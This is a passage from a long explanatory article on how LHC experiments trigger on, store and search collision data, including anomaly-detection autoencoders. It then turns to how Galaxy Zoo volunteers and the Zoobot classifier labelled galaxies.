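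CMS discards many events at the software stage because it could not analyse them promptly afterwards. With more computing power, it could keep more of the events that reach this stage, but it could not recover the 99.7% of crossings that level 1 has already rejected.

### What a trigger can miss

A trigger keeps the collisions that physicists thought to look for and had the capacity to record. In *Realtime Anomaly Detection with the CMS Level-1 Global Trigger Test Crate*, Pearkes (2023) raises the concern that physicists may be missing new particles because they did not design the right trigger.

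The better-understood losses come from the need to limit how much data is recorded. A light new particle might decay into two jets, but ordinary collisions also produce pairs of jets in enormous numbers, and lighter pairs are more common. To keep the rate manageable, physicists discard events below a minimum energy. CMS's standard data include only events in which the jets' momenta perpendicular to the beam add up to at least about 1,000 GeV (a proton's mass is a little under 1 GeV). A particle with a mass well below that could appear in the detector thousands of times without being noticed in the standard data.

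The conditions also reflect what is easy to understand. *Chopping and distilling variational autoencoders for real-time anomaly detection* (2026) points out that CMS and ATLAS have triggers for one electron and for two, but none for four, or for two electrons with two muons. A four-electron event can still pass if one or two of its electrons are energetic enough. Four low-energy electrons could all fall below the thresholds, even though four-electron events are much rarer than single-electron events.

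### Scouting and parking

CMS has two ways to keep more events without new detectors. *Scouting* records many more events by saving only a small summary of each. The high-level trigger already reconstructs jets, muons and other particles to make its decision, so CMS saves those results and discards the raw data. *Parking* keeps the raw data but postpones reconstruction until computers are free.

| CMS data stream, 2018 | Events per second | Megabytes per second | Approximate size of an event | Full reconstruction |
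|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 MB | After about two days |
| Parking | 3,000 | 2,000 | 0.7 MB | Months later |
| Scouting | 5,000 | 40 | 8 kB | Never |

Scouting captured five times as many events as the standard stream while using 4% of the standard stream's data volume. CMS first tried it in the last weeks of 2011. Physicists had raised the thresholds for jets as the collider's beams grew more intense, and they were losing the ability to search for light particles. After several years of scouting, the main constraint was the time the high-level trigger needed to reconstruct each event. Adding graphics chips and simplifying the tracking cut the average time by more than 40%, and in 2022 the scouting stream reached 30,000 events a second, about ten times the standard rate.

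The jets in a scouting event need to add up to only about 300 GeV. Muons in a pair need a momentum of only 3 GeV each, compared with 17 and 8 GeV in the standard data. The summaries are nearly as precise as full events. In *Search for long-lived particles decaying into muons in proton-proton collisions* (2026), the CMS team found that the mass resolution for muon pairs differed by less than 1% from that of full reconstruction, even without further calibration. But physicists cannot return to the raw data if they later want a detail that the summary lacks.

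Scouting has produced at least one first observation, a rare decay of the eta meson into four muons. *Level-1 Trigger and Scouting with Phase-2 Upgraded CMS Detector for HL-LHC* (Rekovic, 2025) credits scouting with the result. The eta meson is a light particle that physicists have known since the 1960s, and theory had predicted the decay.

Parking, the older idea, means recording raw data and processing them much later, as physicists in fixed-target experiments often did. CMS adopted it in 2012, when it parked about 350 events a second on top of a similar standard rate and reconstructed them in 2013. In 2018 it used parking to collect pairs of bottom quarks, because several rare decays of particles containing these quarks had not quite matched the theory. The collider's beams weaken as they circulate for hours, which frees capacity in the trigger. Physicists therefore lowered the muon thresholds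 in steps to keep level 1 close to its limit. They recorded about 10 billion pairs and reconstructed them in 2019, while the collider was shut down. Other CMS data sets from the same period that are rich in bottom quarks contain at most 500 million decays unbiased by the trigger.

Parking works because computers can catch up while the collider is shut down. It would fail if the backlog grew faster than they could clear it during shutdowns. The other big detectors have similar schemes. ATLAS has a reduced "trigger-level" stream and had a delayed one in 2012. LHCb, which specialises in bottom quarks, has a "turbo" stream, and ALICE, which studies collisions of heavy nuclei, can read out its data without a trigger.

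### How an autoencoder scores a collision

Scouting and parking make it easier to keep an event, but the event still has to match one of the conditions at level 1. To look for particles that nobody has thought of, CMS has added *anomaly detection*, in which a program flags items that look unlike most of the data. Astronomers also use it on sky surveys, but they can often point a telescope at the object again.

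The usual tool is an autoencoder, a neural network in two halves. The encoder squeezes the input into a few numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the input from them. Training adjusts both halves to make the output as close to the input as possible. Since there is not enough room to pass everything on, the network can succeed only by learning the regularities in its training data. It rebuilds ordinary events well and unusual ones badly, so the error can serve as the score:

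anomaly score = the sum, over all inputs, of (input − rebuilt input)².

Suppose an event consisted of two numbers, the energies of two jets flying in opposite directions, which usually balance. A network that can pass on only one number would learn to send the average and output it twice, without being given a rule that jets should balance or a description of what might unbalance them. An event with energies of 50 and 48 has an average of 49, so the network outputs 49 and 49, and the score is 1² + 1² = 2. An event with energies of 50 and 10 has an average of 30, and the score is 20² + 20² = 800.

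The trigger keeps events that score above a cut-off.

CMS trains the network on "zero bias" data, which are crossings recorded at random, regardless of what they contain. Any new particle in those data would be so rare that the network would hardly learn to reproduce it.

### Fitting the networks onto the chips

CMS runs two anomaly triggers at level 1. AXOL1TL is part of the global trigger and works on the candidates that the other boards have found: up to ten jets, four electrons or photons, four muons, and the momentum missing from the event. Up to three numbers describe the momentum and direction of each. CICADA works earlier in the chain, on the energy in the calorimeters, which it treats as a picture with 18 × 14 pixels. It can therefore respond to patterns that are lost when the boards reduce the picture to a list of jets.

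A network has to fit into a few per cent of a chip that is already running the other triggers, and it must finish within tens of nanoseconds. The version of AXOL1TL that ran in 2024 had an encoder with layers of only 32, 16 and 8 nodes, and the physicists left out the decoder. They could do this because AXOL1TL is a variational autoencoder, so its training pushes the eight numbers that encode an ordinary event towards a bell curve around zero. An event whose numbers lie far from zero is therefore unusual, and the sum of their squares can replace the rebuilding error as a measure of how unusual it is. Leaving out the decoder halved both the network's size and its running time. Pearkes reports that the network took 50 nanoseconds, which is two ticks of the collider's clock, and used 2.1% of the chip's logic.

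CICADA's designers used a different shortcut, called knowledge distillation. They trained a full autoencoder, the "teacher", and had it score many events. They then trained a much smaller "student" network to predict the teacher's score directly from the picture, without rebuilding it.

In both cases the developers also trained the networks to work with low-precision numbers, which need less circuitry, and used a program called hls4ml to convert the networks into circuit designs. The CMS Collaboration (2026), in *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment*, reports times of 50 to 80 nanoseconds for the two networks.

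The fifth version of AXOL1TL, from 2025, goes back to using the rebuilding error as its score and adds a component that first picks out useful features (Giacalone, 2026, *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*). For most simulated signals, it catches a larger share than the fourth version did at the same total rate.

### What the CMS results show

Before AXOL1TL collected any physics data, its developers tested it on simulated signals. One was a Higgs boson that decays into two hypothetical light particles, each of which decays into two bottom quarks. Pearkes reports that adding AXOL1TL to the 2023 trigger list increased the number of these events that CMS would catch by 46% if AXOL1TL was allowed to accept 1,000 events a second, by 100% at 5,000 and by 133% at 10,000. Raising the rate tenfold less than tripled the gain. The lowest of these rates is less than 1% of the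 roughly 110,000 events a second that level 1 accepts in total.

During 2024 the two triggers selected more than four billion events. Without them, almost 740 million of these events, fewer than one in five, would have been discarded at level 1. A plot of muon-pair masses in the events AXOL1TL selected shows clear peaks for two known particles, the J/psi and the Z boson. The Z, which is heavier and rarer, stands out more than it does in random data, although the network had not been trained to look for either particle.

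*Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (Gandrakota, 2024) notes that both networks give higher scores to events with many particles, and the collaboration adds that the ordinary triggers already collect most events of this type. In the highest-scoring event of 2023 that the rest of level 1 had missed, the trigger counted 12 jets and a weak muon. Full reconstruction found only seven jets, and 75 separate points where protons had collided. The network was trained on data from 2018, when fewer protons collided in each crossing, so it gave a busy crossing a high score. The collaboration now monitors the scores and retrains the networks as conditions change.

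Physicists cannot measure what fraction of unforeseen signals an anomaly trigger would catch. They can test it only on signals they can simulate, and they can simulate only particles that somebody has already imagined. Good results on many different simulated signals still suggest that the trigger would catch others too.

CMS also keeps most of these events in reduced form. *Real-Time Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in the CMS Level-1 Trigger* (2025) describes the triggers as contributing mainly to the scouting streams. Only events above the strictest cut-offs go on to full reconstruction. If something unexpected appeared, physicists would especially want the raw data, but they wouldn't have it for most of the events.

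ATLAS has a counterpart called GELATO, which runs one autoencoder at level 1 and a simpler one in the software stage, on events that the first has selected. Giacalone reported in 2026 that GELATO was selecting one event a second at level 1 and one every ten seconds after the software stage. The targets are 500 and 10 events a second.

### No discovery so far

No anomaly trigger has led to a discovery. The CMS Collaboration does not claim one, and it used the J/psi and Z peaks to check that its trigger works. Bruhwiler's *Anomaly Detection in the CMS Level 1 Trigger* lists a search for new physics in AXOL1TL's data as a planned paper. Vami's September 2026 review, *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, still describes searching the data set as the next step.

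Selecting the events was quicker than analysing them. A single strange event proves nothing, because ordinary processes occasionally produce almost anything, so physicists need to find more such events than those processes would produce. Suppose a new particle accounted for 1,000 of the 740 million events. Chance alone makes a count of 740 million vary by about 27,000 (its square root), so 1,000 more would be invisible. But if all 1,000 had about the same mass, and physicists expected 10,000 ordinary events at that mass, the chance variation would be 100 and the surplus would be ten times as large. To see it, physicists need to plot the right quantity and know accurately how many ordinary events the anomaly trigger lets through.

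CMS has already tried this approach on data that ordinary triggers recorded between 2016 and 2018. Vami describes a search for a heavy particle that decays into two lighter ones, each of which produces a single wide jet. Five programs scored the events, and physicists looked for a peak in the masses of the most anomalous 1% from each program. Three of the programs trained a classifier to tell events in one range of masses from events that represent the ordinary background. If the two groups differ only by chance, the classifier learns nothing useful, but if one contains a new particle, it can learn to pick out those events.

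None of the five programs found a surplus of three sigma. The largest was 2.9 sigma, which chance would produce about once in 500 tries at any one mass, and more often across the many masses the programs searched. Two closely related programs had their largest surplus at 2.3 TeV (a TeV is 1,000 GeV), but two others had theirs at 4.7 and 4.9 TeV. Physicists at Berkeley learned to distrust peaks of this kind in the 1960s, when Alvarez had colleagues vote on real and fake graphs.

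The CMS team also tested the comparison technique on a known particle, the top quark. They applied it to lighter jets without telling the program anything about top quarks, and it isolated them with a significance of more than ten sigma. By checking which inputs the program relied on, the team could work out the particle's mass, about 173 GeV, and that it decays into three jets' worth of particles, including one from a bottom quark. In tests on simulated new particles, all five programs did better than a search that ignores the inner structure of jets, but worse than a search designed for the particle in question.

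So the lack of a discovery in the older data cannot be explained by the tool being unable to find anything. However, those data had already passed triggers that physicists designed with known processes in mind, while the 740 million events from 2024 had not.

### The shutdown and the high-luminosity upgrade

CERN switched off the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) on 29 June 2026 for a shutdown that will last until about 2030. Engineers will replace 1.2 kilometres of the ring, and the upgraded machine, the High-Luminosity LHC, should eventually produce collisions at up to ten times the rate of the original design. Popular Science's *Farewell, atom-smashing Large Hadron Collider* describes a gradual restart from 2028. Until then, physicists have only the data they have already recorded.

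Rekovic gives the plans for the CMS trigger:

| | 2018 | High-luminosity plan |
|---|---|---|
| Proton collisions per crossing | About 38 | Up to about 200 |
| Time for the level-1 decision | 4 microseconds | 12.5 microseconds |
| Level-1 output per second | 100,000 | 750,000 |
| Software-stage output per second | About 1,000 (standard data) | 7,500 |
| Charged-particle tracks at level 1 | No | Yes |

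Level 1 would keep about 2.5% of 30 million crossings a second, compared with 0.33% in 2018, and the software stage would still keep 1% of what it receives. Much of the extra capacity only makes up for crowding, because with 200 collisions per crossing the physicists expect to need up to 500,000 events a second at level 1 to keep their earlier thresholds. The tracks help by letting the hardware work out which of the 200 collisions a particle came from.

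CMS also plans to extend scouting to level 1. Separate processors would receive the trigger's rough candidates from all 40 million crossings a second. According to *Probing light axion-like particles in vector boson fusion at CMS* (2026), this should record collisions with virtually no thresholds. The information will be crude, but it would be the first CMS data that do not depend on the level-1 decision. Physicists have already built a demonstrator and used its muon data to look for heavy, slow particles that take several crossings to leave the detector. The ordinary trigger handles such particles badly because it evaluates one crossing at a time.

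The upgrade also needs faster software. CMS has tested a neural network that reconstructs all the particles in an event in one step. It takes 0.02 seconds on a graphics chip, compared with 0.11 seconds for the standard program on an ordinary processor. Simulation also takes a lot of computing time, because physicists need simulated collisions to know what the detector should record. For one small part of the ALICE detector, a neural network is about a million times faster than the full simulation. According to Giacalone, if such networks replace the program that generates the collisions, the program that follows particles through the detector will take the most computing time. If they replace that program as well, the bottleneck will move to the trigger and reconstruction.

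### Data or ideas

The collider has revealed more than 85 new hadrons, which are combinations of known quarks, but no new elementary particle since the Higgs boson in 2012. Better triggers and analysis would help most if new particles were already appearing in the detectors and going unrecognised. No improvement in analysis would directly address the two other explanations for the lack of new elementary particles.

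The theory may be the problem. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, predicted the W, the Z, the top quark and the Higgs before experiments found them. It also implied that a collider with the LHC's energy would find either the Higgs or something else. No theory gives a comparably firm mass for any undiscovered particle. Vami asks whether physicists are testing the wrong models and whether anyone has thought of the right one yet. *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Anomaly Detection in LHC Collider Searches* (2025) attributes the interest in anomaly detection to the lack of breakthroughs in searches for new physics. Anomaly detection is partly an attempt to search without a theory, but physicists would still need one to explain what they found.

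Alternatively, the collider's energy may be too low to make the next particle. The data would then contain no examples of it, although very precise measurements of known particles might show its indirect effects. CMS has ruled out new particles with masses up to several TeV in a wide range of models. The upgrade does little to raise the energy. Rekovic gives the planned figure as 14 TeV or more, and 14 TeV would be only 3% above the present 13.6 TeV.

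Analysis still matters a great deal for processes that physicists know exist but have trouble seeing. A standard measure of how clearly a signal stands out is S/√B, where S is the number of signal events and B the number of background events. Ten times as much data multiplies S and B by ten and S/√B by √10, or about 3.2. Better software can also raise S/√B by reducing B. ATLAS physicists recently trained a larger network to identify the quark behind each jet, using 7.7 billion simulated jets instead of 417 million. At strict settings it mistook charm-quark jets for bottom-quark jets up to 1.8 times less often. Where charm-quark jets are the main background, dividing B by 1.8 raises S/√B by a factor of √1.8, or 1.34, the same gain as from 80% more data, which would take years to collect.

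The same kind of improvement is far from enough in other cases. LHCb's new jet-recognition program finds up to 53% more jets from charm quarks. Even with it, the collaboration could show only that Higgs bosons decay into charm quarks at less than about 1,000 times the predicted rate, based on data from 2016. A better classifier cannot close that gap without many more collisions.

The evidence suggests that the lack of new particle discoveries is not simply due to a shortage of analysis. Thousands of physicists have searched the recorded data for over a decade, guided by particular models, and anomaly searches, which need no particular model, have found nothing either. The strongest remaining case for more analysis is in the events that triggers used to discard, and the 740 million events from 2024 are the first large sample of them. Agents based on language models can already run parts of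 a collider analysis and might speed up that search during the shutdown. Any surplus they found would need to be confirmed, but ATLAS may have few comparable events because its own anomaly trigger was still running at a tiny fraction of its target rate weeks before the collider stopped. The next chance to collect more is years away.

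## Volunteers and the first classifiers, 1990s to 2026

Astronomers, unlike collider physicists, could keep all their images, but in the early 1990s they lacked people to label what the images contained. A new photographic survey at Palomar Observatory was covering the northern sky, and scanning machines were turning its glass plates into about three terabytes of digital images. Astronomers expected to find some 50 million galaxies and two billion stars in these images. At Annie Jump Cannon's top speed of three stars a minute, classifying the stars alone would take more than 1,200 years without a break.

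Usama Fayyad of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory wrote the program SKICAT with the astronomers Nicholas Weir and George Djorgovski. SKICAT found each object on a digitised plate and measured about 40 of its properties, such as brightness, area and elongation. It then sorted the objects with a *decision tree*, which is a series of tests. Each test compares one property with a fixed value and sends the object down one of two branches, until the object reaches a label such as "star" or "galaxy". A learning program chooses the tests. It tries many properties and values on labelled examples, keeps the test that best separates the classes, and repeats this within each branch. A tree with too many branches fits its training examples closely but classifies new objects poorly, so Fayyad's team grew many trees from different parts of the training set and kept only the rules that were statistically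 significant.

The labels came from sharper electronic images of a small part of the survey, in which astronomers could easily identify objects too faint to identify on the plates. Trained on the plate measurements of the same objects, SKICAT could then sort faint objects across the whole survey. It was about 94% accurate and reached objects roughly 2.5 times dimmer than earlier catalogues had classified. On faint objects it did better than an astronomer looking at the same plate. With a 6% error rate, 120 million of two billion objects would still be mislabelled.

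SKICAT separated stars from galaxies, which is easier than sorting galaxies by shape. In 1995 a group of astronomers had experts classify just over 800 galaxies to train neural networks. *Ideas for Citizen Science in Astronomy* (2014) describes a weakness of such programs. Developers often gave them measurements such as colour along with a galaxy's shape, and these measurements, which only correlate with shape, came to dominate the classification.

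### One student and 48,023 galaxies

Elliptical galaxies are smooth and contain mostly old, red stars, while spiral galaxies have rotating discs with arms where new, blue stars form. Astronomers who needed a large sample of ellipticals therefore often selected red galaxies. Kevin Schawinski, a doctoral student at Oxford, wanted to study how star formation stops in ellipticals, but selecting by colour would have excluded those still forming stars.

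Kevin Schawinski examined 48,023 galaxies by eye in images from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, which was photographing about a quarter of the sky from New Mexico. Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2008) report in *Galaxy Zoo* that 18% of the ellipticals he found were forming stars, compared with 5% in a sample that other astronomers had selected by different criteria.

His sample covered only about 5% of the Sloan galaxies, all fairly near and bright. Schawinski has said that the work took him about a week. At that speed, he could have classified all 893,212 objects in about 19 tedious weeks, but with only one person's opinion on each galaxy, nobody could have known how often he was wrong. Classifying each galaxy 38 times would have taken him nearly 14 years, and every opinion would still have come from the same person.

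Schawinski, the astronomer Chris Lintott and their colleagues therefore put the galaxies on a website, Galaxy Zoo, in July 2007. They modelled it on Stardust@home, whose volunteers searched images for dust grains that a spacecraft had brought back. *Citizen science* of this kind, in which unpaid volunteers do part of the research, was new to astrophysics. Visitors to Galaxy Zoo read a short tutorial and had to classify more than 11 of 15 test galaxies correctly. The site then showed them one galaxy after another, with six buttons: elliptical, clockwise spiral, anticlockwise spiral, other spiral (such as edge-on), merger, and "star or don't know".

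The team had expected a few thousand people to finish the job in a couple of years. According to *A Zoo of Galaxies* (2013), 20,000 classifications an hour were arriving within 12 hours of the launch, and 60,000 an hour after 40 hours. After ten days the total was about eight million. By the following spring, about 100,000 people had made more than 40 million classifications, an average of 38 per galaxy.

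### Turning votes into labels

The team first removed votes that were obviously not genuine. They discarded the votes of 36 users who had classified several galaxies more than five times each. Where anyone else had voted twice on a galaxy, usually by double-clicking, they kept only the first vote. These steps removed about 4% of the data.

The simplest way to combine the rest is to count every vote equally. The team also tried giving more weight to people who tended to agree with others. Everyone starts with a weight of 1, and the program repeats two calculations until the results stop changing:

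- a class's share of the vote on a galaxy = the weights of the people who chose that class / the weights of everyone who voted on that galaxy
- a person's weight = the average share of the classes that person chose, over all the galaxies they classified, rescaled so that the average weight stays at 1.

If three people call a galaxy spiral and two call it elliptical, "spiral" has 60% of the vote. If the three usually agree with other people and get weights of 1.2 each, while the other two get 0.7 each, the share for "spiral" rises to 3.6 / 5 = 72%.

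A galaxy entered the "clean" catalogue if one class had at least 80% of the vote, and the "superclean" catalogue at 95%. Weighting the votes increased the number of clean ellipticals from 184,743 to 219,326 and changed almost none of the existing labels. Lintott and colleagues acknowledge that weighting gives more influence to people who agree with the majority, even when the majority is wrong, and less to a careful observer who sees a faint spiral arm that others miss.

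In the unweighted version, 291,626 objects reached 80%, about a third of the total. The catalogue therefore has high purity but leaves out most of the galaxies. Volunteers also tended to call small or faint galaxies elliptical when they could see no arms, so anyone studying the whole population has to correct for distance and brightness.

The team checked the volunteers against professionals in three samples. Of the 10,868 galaxies in the clean catalogue that Schawinski had called elliptical, the volunteers called 10,858 elliptical. However, 1,676 of the volunteers' 12,534 ellipticals were not on his list. Most of these were probably galaxies with a smooth disc, which astronomers hesitate to call elliptical, but the tutorial had not mentioned discs. A comparison with galaxies that three experts had classified supported this explanation. The volunteers also agreed with the physicist Michael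 Longo on the direction of the arms in 99.6% of the spirals in a sample he had compiled. The team looked again at the ten disagreements and found that Longo was wrong in all of them.

These tests cover only galaxies on which the volunteers agreed. Fewer than half of Schawinski's 48,023 galaxies met that condition, and the rest were presumably harder for everyone to classify. *Galaxy Zoo 1* (2010) made the classifications of nearly 900,000 galaxies public, so that other astronomers could set their own cut-offs for agreement. The Sloan survey then added the votes for 667,945 of them to its database, as *The Eighth Data Release of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey* (2011) describes.

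### Why most spirals seemed to turn anticlockwise

Longo reported in 2007 that spiral galaxies seemed to rotate in one direction more often than the other, which would mean the universe has a special axis. The Galaxy Zoo team added the two spiral buttons partly to test this with a much larger sample. They found 18,471 clean anticlockwise spirals and 17,100 clockwise ones, which is more than seven sigma from an even split.

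Land, Slosar and colleagues (2008), in *Galaxy Zoo*, looked for other explanations. The excess was about the same at every distance, although a real effect might be expected to vary. It was also larger in the raw votes (52.5% anticlockwise) than in the clean catalogue (51.9%). Volunteers in general clicked the anticlockwise button more often, so a few mischievous people could not have caused the excess.

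To test the volunteers for bias, the team put altered copies of 91,303 images on the site, some in black and white and some mirrored. Mirroring turns a clockwise spiral into an anticlockwise one, so if the excess of anticlockwise spirals was real, the mirrored images should have shown an equally large excess of clockwise ones. In the black-and-white copies, the average galaxy received 6.0% of its votes for anticlockwise and 5.5% for clockwise. In the mirrored copies the figures were 5.9% and 5.6%, so volunteers still chose anticlockwise more often. When the team counted only galaxies that passed the 80% cut-off both before and after mirroring, they found 739 clockwise and 739 anticlockwise spirals.

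Hardly any galaxies in the clean catalogue had the wrong label, because about 35 volunteers would have had to make the same mistake. The bias made it slightly easier for an anticlockwise spiral to reach the 80% cut-off. The team could not tell whether the website's design or human vision caused it. They corrected the totals by lowering the cut-off for clockwise spirals to 78%, which gave 18,467 clockwise and 18,471 anticlockwise. They found no preferred direction in the sky.

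Averaging 38 people's votes reduces the error from their independent mistakes by a factor of √38, or about 6, but it does not reduce a bias they all share. More volunteers would only have made the false excess look more certain. The team could detect this bias because each galaxy had many votes and they could change the images. Neither was true of most catalogues compiled by a single expert.

Land and colleagues called their own correction crude. In *Does the Universe Have a Handedness?* (2008), Longo objected that they had applied one correction to all galaxies, although the direction of the arms is much easier to see in large, bright ones. *Reanalysis of the spin direction distribution of Galaxy Zoo SDSS spiral galaxies* (2023) compares how often volunteers pressed the same button for the two sets of images, so that any preference for a button cancels out. The counts for both buttons then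 show roughly 2% more galaxies that really turn anticlockwise. The probabilities of a difference that large arising by chance were 0.13 and 0.21, so the evidence is weak. The difference is also within Land and colleagues' upper limit on any real excess.

The same trial tested whether colour influenced the choice between spiral and elliptical. Without colour, the average share of votes for "elliptical" rose from 55% to 56%, a change the team considered small enough to ignore for most purposes. They could not compare the new votes with those from 2007, because people became more careful once they were taking part in a test.

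### Objects nobody had asked about

A few weeks after the launch, Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher, noticed a coloured smudge below a spiral galaxy and asked about it on the project's forum. None of the six buttons fitted it. According to *Galaxy Zoo* (2011), a review of the project, other volunteers had seen the object before her, but she was the first to ask what it was. The forum was as important as the buttons here, because she could ask her question there and get an answer from an astronomer.

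The object became known as Hanny's Voorwerp, from the Dutch for "object". It is a huge cloud of gas in which ionised oxygen glows green, although no nearby star or other source is bright enough to light it. Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2009), in *Galaxy Zoo*, proposed that the light came from a quasar in the neighbouring galaxy that has since faded. A quasar is the brilliant centre of a galaxy whose black hole is swallowing gas. On this explanation, the cloud still glows from light that left the quasar before it faded. *Proceedings of the 2011 New York Workshop on Computer, Earth and Space* (2011) puts the quasar's bright period at about 100,000 years ago. Keel, Lintott and colleagues (2012), in *The History and Environment of a Faded Quasar*, followed up with observations from the Hubble Space Telescope. Van Arkel is an author of the 2009 and 2012 papers.

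One person noticed the cloud in a few seconds, but the Hubble paper came five years later. Volunteers had sped up the analysis, but professional astronomers still needed spectra and time on large telescopes to confirm and explain discoveries. Once people knew what to look for, they found more than forty similar clouds, according to *Ideas for Citizen Science in Astronomy*. Volunteers also collected small, round, green objects that they named "Green Peas", which turned out to be compact galaxies forming stars extremely fast.

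### Collisions and DNA as puzzles

The Galaxy Zoo team opened its software to other fields in 2009 through the Zooniverse website, where more than two million people have since registered. One of its projects brought back a job that bubble-chamber scanners had done by hand. Physicists at the ATLAS experiment wondered whether Higgs bosons sometimes decay into unknown neutral particles, which would fly a short distance unseen and then break up into visible ones. In a picture of such a collision, several tracks would spread from a point away from the centre, much like the Vs in Alvarez's photographs.

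Higgs Hunters, which opened in 2014, asked volunteers to mark such points. About 32,000 people marked 1.2 million features in about 39,000 images. Some images came from simulations, so the physicists knew the right answers. On these, the volunteers' combined judgment compared well with the experiment's own software. The project found no new particle. Its images were also very little data for a collider, since CMS, at the 1,000 events a second it saved in 2018, would record 39,000 events in 39 seconds.

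In genomics, volunteers helped align sequences. To compare the same gene in several species, biologists write the sequences in rows and insert gaps so that matching letters line up in columns. The number of possible arrangements grows so quickly with the number of sequences that no computer can try them all, so programs take shortcuts and can miss good solutions. In Phylo, an online game that a group at McGill University in Montreal launched in 2010, players slide coloured blocks representing the letters to match colours, and lose points for gaps. Players started from alignments that a program had made and improved up to 70% of the pieces that the group tested.

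The same group later put a simpler version inside a commercial game, *Borderlands 3*. Players of *Borderlands Science* helped align a million gene sequences from microbes in the human body. The resulting alignment gave a better family tree of the microbes than leading programs produced without the players.

| Project | People | Contributions | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo, to spring 2008 | About 100,000 | 40 million classifications | 400 |
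| Higgs Hunters | About 32,000 | 1.2 million marked features | 38 |
| Phylo, first results | Over 12,000 | Over 350,000 solutions | 29 |
| Borderlands Science, to 2024 | Over 4 million | Over 135 million puzzles | 34 |

A few enthusiasts classified more than 100,000 galaxies each, which inflated Galaxy Zoo's average per volunteer. The most common total was about 30, close to the averages in the other projects. Scientists who want more volunteer labour therefore have to recruit more people or keep the enthusiasts interested. The number of Galaxy Zoo classifications jumped whenever the team sent out a newsletter.

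### Twenty billion galaxies

Volunteers made 36 million classifications in the about 140 days between the launch in July 2007 and 28 November. A full year at that rate would bring in about 94 million, which is an overestimate because public interest was highest at the start.

The Rubin Observatory's ten-year survey of the southern sky should detect about 20 billion galaxies. At 94 million classifications a year, volunteers would need about 213 years to classify each galaxy once and about 8,100 years to give each one 38 votes. Even at the record rate of 60,000 classifications an hour, sustained day and night, giving each galaxy 38 votes would take more than 1,400 years.

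Many of those galaxies will be smudges that nobody could classify, so volunteers would have fewer to examine. Pearson, Dickinson and colleagues (2025), in *Galaxy Zoo*, had about 350,000 objects from a camera on the Subaru telescope in Hawaii but showed volunteers only the brightest 47,347, because most of the fainter ones would have looked featureless and bored them. If volunteers were shown the same share of Rubin's galaxies, collecting 38 votes on each would still take about 1,100 years.

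### How volunteers trained Zoobot

The votes were also the large training set that earlier neural networks had lacked. In a second round, volunteers answered more detailed questions, such as whether a galaxy had a bar across its centre. *Galaxy Zoo 2* (Willett, Lintott and colleagues, 2013) reports more than 16 million classifications of 304,122 galaxies. Soon afterwards, programmers competed in a public contest to predict these votes from the images alone. The winning entry, by Sander Dieleman, was a convolutional neural network, which applies small filters across an image and combines their results into larger patterns, layer by layer. On images where volunteers strongly agreed, it matched their answer more than 99% of the time for most questions.

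Zoobot, which Mike Walmsley and colleagues developed for Galaxy Zoo, is a network of the same general type. It predicts how many volunteers would choose each answer, so its predictions can show uncertainty. Its training takes the number of votes into account, so Zoobot learns less from a galaxy in which three of five volunteers saw a bar than from one in which 30 of 50 did.

The team also uses Zoobot to decide which galaxies people should see. In *active learning*, a program selects the unlabelled examples from which it would learn most, people label those, and the program trains again. Choosing images on which the program is unsure is not quite enough, because some galaxies are so blurred that people would disagree about them for ever. Walmsley's group ran several slightly different versions of the network and looked for images on which each version was confident but they contradicted one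 another. For a yes-or-no question, uncertainty in bits is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the predicted chance that a volunteer will answer yes. The score of an image is H of the average prediction minus the average H of the separate predictions. Suppose one version predicts 90% and another 10%. Their average is 50%, for which H is 1, while H for each separate prediction is 0.47, so the score is 0.53. If both versions predict 50%, the score is 1 − 1 = 0. Both versions have then already learned that volunteers would be split, and asking more people would teach them nothing.

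In simulations that Walmsley's group published in 2020, this method needed 35% to 60% fewer labelled galaxies, depending on the feature. The group then used it on 314,000 galaxies from a newer survey with a telescope in Chile. Volunteers gave 7.5 million classifications, at least 30 for each of about 140,000 galaxies and around five for each of the rest. The network matched confident volunteer answers about 99% of the time. In 2023 the group used the network's successor to classify 8.7 million galaxies. At the 2007 pace, volunteers would have needed three and a half years to give each of those galaxies 38 votes.

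The Subaru project combined volunteers with a classifier. Volunteers alone classified the first 16,671 images, with at least 40 people looking at each. Pearson and colleagues trained Zoobot further on the results, and it then handled the simpler galaxies among the remaining 30,676 while volunteers concentrated on the difficult ones. In a little over six months, tens of thousands of people made almost four million classifications. They also found 51 new gravitational lenses, galaxies whose mass bends the light of a more distant galaxy behind them. The yearly rate of classifications was less than a tenth of that in 2007. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because a classification now involves several questions, but volunteer effort had clearly not grown with the surveys.

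A larger training set also brings diminishing returns. Butterworth and Spindler (2026), in *The effects of image augmentations when training machine learning models in astronomy*, trained an older version of Zoobot on different shares of 230,000 volunteer-labelled images. Programmers often enlarge a training set with altered copies, such as rotated images. The copies helped a lot when the set was small and much less when it was large, and a network of a given size eventually reached a limit that more copies could not raise. The network may soon have enough examples of ordinary shapes, but the same is not true of rare objects. Zoobot learned from ten of the eleven questions that volunteers answered. It skipped the one about rare features because people could give several answers to it at once.

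A network trained on volunteers' votes also learns their habits. The volunteers of 2007 had not heard that a smooth disc matters, so a program that reproduced their answers perfectly would also class galaxies with smooth discs as ellipticals.

### Rings that a program listed as doubles

In June 2024 an online class of volunteers in India noticed two overlapping rings around a faint galaxy on a radio map of the sky. Each ring was about a million light years across. The volunteers belonged to RAD@home, which trains students and other science graduates to read such maps. Astronomers had found only about a dozen of these "odd radio circles", and nobody is sure how they form. The new one was the most distant and most powerful found so far.

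Hota, Dabhade and colleagues (2025), in *RAD@home discovery of extragalactic radio rings and odd radio circles*, describe an object that an automated search had already listed among thousands of giant radio galaxies as an elongated double. Most large radio sources are doubles, because two jets of particles leave the central galaxy in opposite directions. They argue that a program handles common shapes efficiently but does badly on types that are scarce in its training set. They also cite a comparison in which volunteers classified extended radio sources better than automated methods did.

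The people who run the volunteer project wrote the paper. One overlooked ring does not show how often programs or people miss such objects, and nobody has a complete list of odd radio circles to measure either against. The volunteers had also received structured training, and professional astronomers checked what they posted.

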